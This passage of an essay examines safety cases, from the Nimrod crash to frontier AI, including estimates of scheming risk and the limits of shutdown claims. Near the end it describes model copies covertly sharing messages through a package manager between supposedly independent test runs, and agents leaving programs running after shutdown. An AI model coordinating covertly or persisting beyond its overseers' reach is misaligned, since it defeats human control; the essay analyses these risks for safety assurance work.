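A reviewer could have spotted most of the warning signs without knowing anything about aircraft. Counting the open hazards would have shown that the analysis was unfinished. The reviewer could then have picked out the hazards that involved a catastrophic fire and asked what evidence had moved each one from "Open" to "Tolerable".

In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A reviewer could have asked which safety case entries the ministry's team had reopened as a result. The reviewer could also have learned something useful by phoning RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the personnel or engineers there had helped to write the safety case, and very few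 knew it existed.

An auditor who checked only the procedure might have missed all this, because the manufacturer had delivered its reports, the customer had accepted them and an independent adviser had signed. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases generally checked process rather than substance, and that the documents often gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash.

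An AI developer could easily make the "safe anyway" mistake about a model that has been public for a year without a disaster. In the seven-day example, staff might say that they have never needed to take a system offline in an emergency. This is no evidence that they could do it in time, but it might make them check less carefully.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. ONR includes the review's list of shortcomings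 in its guide for nuclear inspectors.

### Whether a search for defeaters answers Leveson

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that the task of making a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, and may overlook or explain away evidence against it. She would rather they tried to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint when he called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies".

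The usual reply is that a modern safety case includes a documented search for defeaters, so the people writing it have to look for reasons why it might be wrong. Nimrod is a good test of this reply because the crucial doubt, H73, was already on the list of hazards. Under Assurance 2.0, an open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, so the handover in 2004 could not have counted as completion. That would have been a considerable improvement on a meeting in which the supplier could leave out the numbers.

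But the ministry's team then rated the hazard "Tolerable", which is roughly the same as accepting a residual doubt, and the same rules would have let the case through at that point. Software can check that somebody has closed a doubt, but not whether they had a good reason. At the ministry, the people making that judgement already believed the aircraft was safe.

Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness, because engineers can also carry out a hazard analysis as a formality if they think they know the answer. BAE did a bad job of identifying and assessing hazards, which is just the kind of work she would emphasise. She therefore seems right about the motive, but her remedy seems less convincing. A search for defeaters answers her objection only if the people who search, and the people who judge the answers, are willing to find a fatal flaw. Even then, selective recording of doubts would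 remain a problem.

Researchers could test the disagreement by planting the same faults in copies of a design and randomly assigning teams to write an ordinary safety case, write one with a documented search for defeaters, or do a hazard analysis with the stated aim of showing that the design is unsafe. If Leveson is right, the teams writing ordinary safety cases should miss more faults and be more confident. If her critics are right, the teams that search for defeaters should do about as well as those doing the hazard analysis.

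Such an experiment would need many teams. Suppose teams find a particular fault 50% of the time with one method and 70% with another. Researchers would need about 90 teams for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several faults in each design would reduce the number of teams needed, but a team that finds one fault is probably more likely to find the others, so planting ten faults would not reduce the number tenfold.

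### The evidence that safety cases work

NASA sponsored the most thorough search for evidence on whether safety cases work. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases with Applications to Aviation* (2015), by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, describes how several industries use the method. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, including better organised information and clearer responsibilities, and collected evidence for and against each.

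The support they found came largely from practitioners' experience and judgement, and little came from controlled comparisons. People who have spent years writing assurance cases are well placed to explain how the cases help, but they are also more likely than other engineers to believe that the cases do help. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence that such cases are effective, though most practitioners think they are.

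Accident statistics cannot easily fill the gap, because the accidents that matter most are rare. Suppose an industry has had one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rate × t):

- With the old rate, the chance of 20 years without an accident is e^(−2), or about 14%.
- With the halved rate, it is e^(−1), or about 37%.

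Twenty years without an accident would therefore be only 2.7 times as likely if safety cases worked this well as if they had no effect. We would need 30 years without an accident to reject the old rate at the 5% level.

Other changes also make the comparison difficult. Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but safety cases were only one of the changes that followed Lord Cullen's inquiry. A different agency also took over regulation of the platforms. The Ministry of Defence's purchasing organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, credits the Nimrod Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety, and counts the new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, among the most significant. Better safety cases may have contributed, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes. Airliners are extremely safe even though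 certification does not require a safety case. An industry can therefore be safe without one, but we can't infer from this whether a safety case would help an industry with weaker engineering standards.

It is easier to study whether safety cases improve decisions than whether they improve safety. The outsiders who wrote an argument about the Large Hadron Collider raised doubts that CERN's experts accepted, which is encouraging. A better study would have given a second team the same amount of time to do an ordinary hazard analysis and compared the results.

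An AI developer could check whether safety case reviews affect its decisions by recording what it plans to do before each review and what it does afterwards. If 50 reviews never change a release date, a safeguard or a training plan, it will be hard to believe that they improve decisions. Even if reviews often change plans, someone will still have to check whether the changes were improvements, because a developer might add a filter that looks good in the document but that users can evade in minutes.

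### Whether AI developers write the argument too late

The Nimrod safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. Haddon-Cave agreed with two safety specialists at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that it is counterproductive to reverse-engineer the safety case that engineers should have written during development. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to AI safety cases that begin at release, because by then the argument can no longer guide decisions made during development.

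Their example of how to do better concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model can help with these partly because its training data included relevant information, and there is too much data for developers to remove all of it. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse, and add a further technique to reduce the harmful answers that remain. Training on ratings can also make a model *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept this side effect. A test of the finished model might show that it refuses dangerous requests, but not which side effects the developer had accepted to achieve this or which alternatives it had rejected.

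Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal for separate safety cases for each stage of development, such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. They think arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter more as models become more capable and remain opaque, and they dispute the suggestion that such arguments matter only for less capable systems. The loss of the Nimrod supports their view, because Haddon-Cave traced it partly to years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which tests of the aircraft would not have detected.

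A late safety case can still prevent an accident. Haddon-Cave believed that even the Nimrod case, decades late, could have done so. AI developers will also always get some of the best evidence late, because they know less in advance than aircraft designers do. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only by training it. OpenAI makes a similar point about the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability, though its guidelines for training runs suggest that it does not want to wait until release.

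How much an early argument can achieve is still disputed, but developers could find out. Before training, a team would list the hazards it expects and the controls it plans to use, then compare the list with the serious problems that testing and use later reveal. If there were 20 such problems, and the team had listed 15 of them and changed the training because of them, Feakins and colleagues would be right about the value of starting early. If the team had listed only three, the developer would probably do better to spend more on tests, monitoring and limited releases.

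### Whether companies will write demanding cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce strong enough safety cases for the most dangerous AI systems. In early 2025, he estimated that if companies built AI within four years that could replace the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, they would have less than a 20% chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case for it. He roughly defined such a case as an argument that the company's lifetime chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25%.

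One obstacle is security. A stolen model could run without its owner's safeguards, so the developer would have to protect the weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Another is scheming, about which Greenblatt reasons roughly as follows:

1. Even if all the evidence about scheming turned out favourably, he could imagine lowering his estimate of its probability only to about 3%. He thought an outcome this good was perhaps 15% likely.
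2. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 12.
3. A safeguards argument might provide some of this. But he thought there was about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at a cost that left the company competitive.

These are one person's judgements, and the usual doubts about numerical confidence apply. The calculation is still useful because critics can see from it what they have to dispute. Someone who thinks good evidence could lower the probability of scheming to 0.5% would need safeguards to reduce the risk by only a factor of two.

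Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases for frontier AI, is more optimistic. He thinks a chain of AI systems could make developers more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system is safe. People would first establish that one system is trustworthy. That system would then help build and check a more capable one, and so on. But 90% confidence leaves a 10% doubt, which is 40 times Greenblatt's limit. Each step in a long chain must also be very reliable, since ten steps that each have a 99% chance of preserving safety give about 90% overall. Clymer's optimism therefore doesn't contradict Greenblatt's forecast about high-assurance cases.

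Greenblatt also expected that companies unable to write such a case would go ahead anyway, because a pause long enough to fix the problem would leave them unable to compete. He thought a comparatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, since it could use its models to reduce the risks from others. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 fits his expectation that companies would accept only short delays. A better test will come when a team cannot complete the safety argument for an important training run while a competitor is ahead. If the company delays the run for months, Greenblatt was too pessimistic. Outsiders could judge this only if they had a list of planned runs, approval dates and any vetoes.

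His other worry, which is close to Leveson's, is that researchers would reason worse if they had to argue that a model is safe, as a safety case requires. He would prefer them to report risks and collect evidence, especially evidence of danger that others can check. He is also concerned about tests that would go into a safety case if the results were good but would change nobody's actions if they were bad. A developer can check for this by asking, before each test, what it would do differently after a bad result.

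Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They see Greenblatt's worry as a version of the old complaint about "paper safety", in which people use a document to approve a system without making the system safer. Their reply describes good practice fairly, but Greenblatt was predicting what researchers would actually do, and the Nimrod case shows that people can fall well short of that standard.

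Other defenders value what authors learn from trying to write a safety case. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases led him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people and then persuade the other copies with the argument that convinced it. He concluded that developers may need a variety of models that do not share weaknesses.

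Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute uses the method to plan research. The team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an example of such an argument. It concerns a training method in which AI systems debate so that a judge can reward honest answers, and it depends on four claims:

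- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become significantly less honest during use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Nobody could responsibly release a powerful system based on this sketch, because its claims depend on unsolved research problems. But researchers can see from it what to work on, and critics can dispute the second claim without disputing the others. A written argument lets outsiders object to specific steps. For example, reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming could cite the CrowdStrike failure as a counterexample to the step about human oversight because Google DeepMind had written that step down.

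Greenblatt could answer that a risk report can list the same gaps without pushing its author towards a reassuring conclusion. The instructions authors receive probably matter more than the name of the document. A developer could test this by giving two teams the same raw evidence about a model and asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report. Outsiders who had seen all the evidence would count the damaging facts each team left out. They could also compare the teams' predictions with the results of tests that neither team had seen.

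### Where a capable AI system ends

Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, raises a more basic difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He doubts that the community's methods can simply be applied to advanced AI, and argues that anyone who tries will immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. Researchers study these same problems in *agent foundations*, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

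Safety engineers usually begin by drawing a *system boundary* between the system, which is mostly what the designer controls, and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case will miss risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the author has to deal with risks the designer cannot control. Engineers then specify the environmental conditions in which the system should be safe, called the *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these might be dry motorways in daylight. Engineers usually concentrate on intended use and leave out deliberate misuse.

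The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows why it is hard to define where an AI agent begins and ends. OpenAI's models used an internal package manager, a service that supplies software, as a message board to share discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether the agent in this case was the model's weights, one running copy, that copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated through the board. He points out that each answer suggests a different thing to fix. A safety case about a single copy might show that the copy could not break out by itself, yet fail to account for what the group could do.

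A defender of safety cases can reply that engineers don't need a theory of agency to draw a useful boundary around what the developer controls and state it as an assumption that others may challenge. A boundary around OpenAI's whole research infrastructure would have included every copy of the model and the package manager, which OpenAI ran. Someone would then have asked whether the copies could communicate.

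The reply is weaker when a system can extend its own reach. Unlike a car, an AI agent with internet access may be able to open accounts, run programs on other companies' servers or leave instructions that later agents will find. It can then change what the system includes after the author has defined its boundary, and operate outside the conditions in which the developer tested it. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the agent cannot do this, or that the developer would notice if it did. This claim is fairly easy to investigate for an agent in a well-isolated environment, but Long's objection seems largely correct for an agent with wide internet access.

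The seven-day claim has this problem too. Suppose that within a day the developer shuts down every server running the model. If an agent had already scheduled programs on a rented machine, or left a plan in a shared file that a different model follows, the dangerous activity could continue although "the system" is offline. The author could widen the claim to cover everything the agent set in motion, but the developer would then need a record of everything it did. Rehearsals would also have to include finding and stopping the programs the agent had left behind.

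Before releasing an agent, developers could check whether the boundary problem is manageable by asking two teams to draw the agent's boundary separately. Large differences would suggest that the concept is unclear in practice. Over the following year, investigators would trace the causes of each serious incident and note whether they included something both teams had left out. If this rarely happened, ordinary engineering judgement would be good enough for that kind of agent. If it happened often, developers would have reason to keep such agents in more restricted settings until theorists made more progress.
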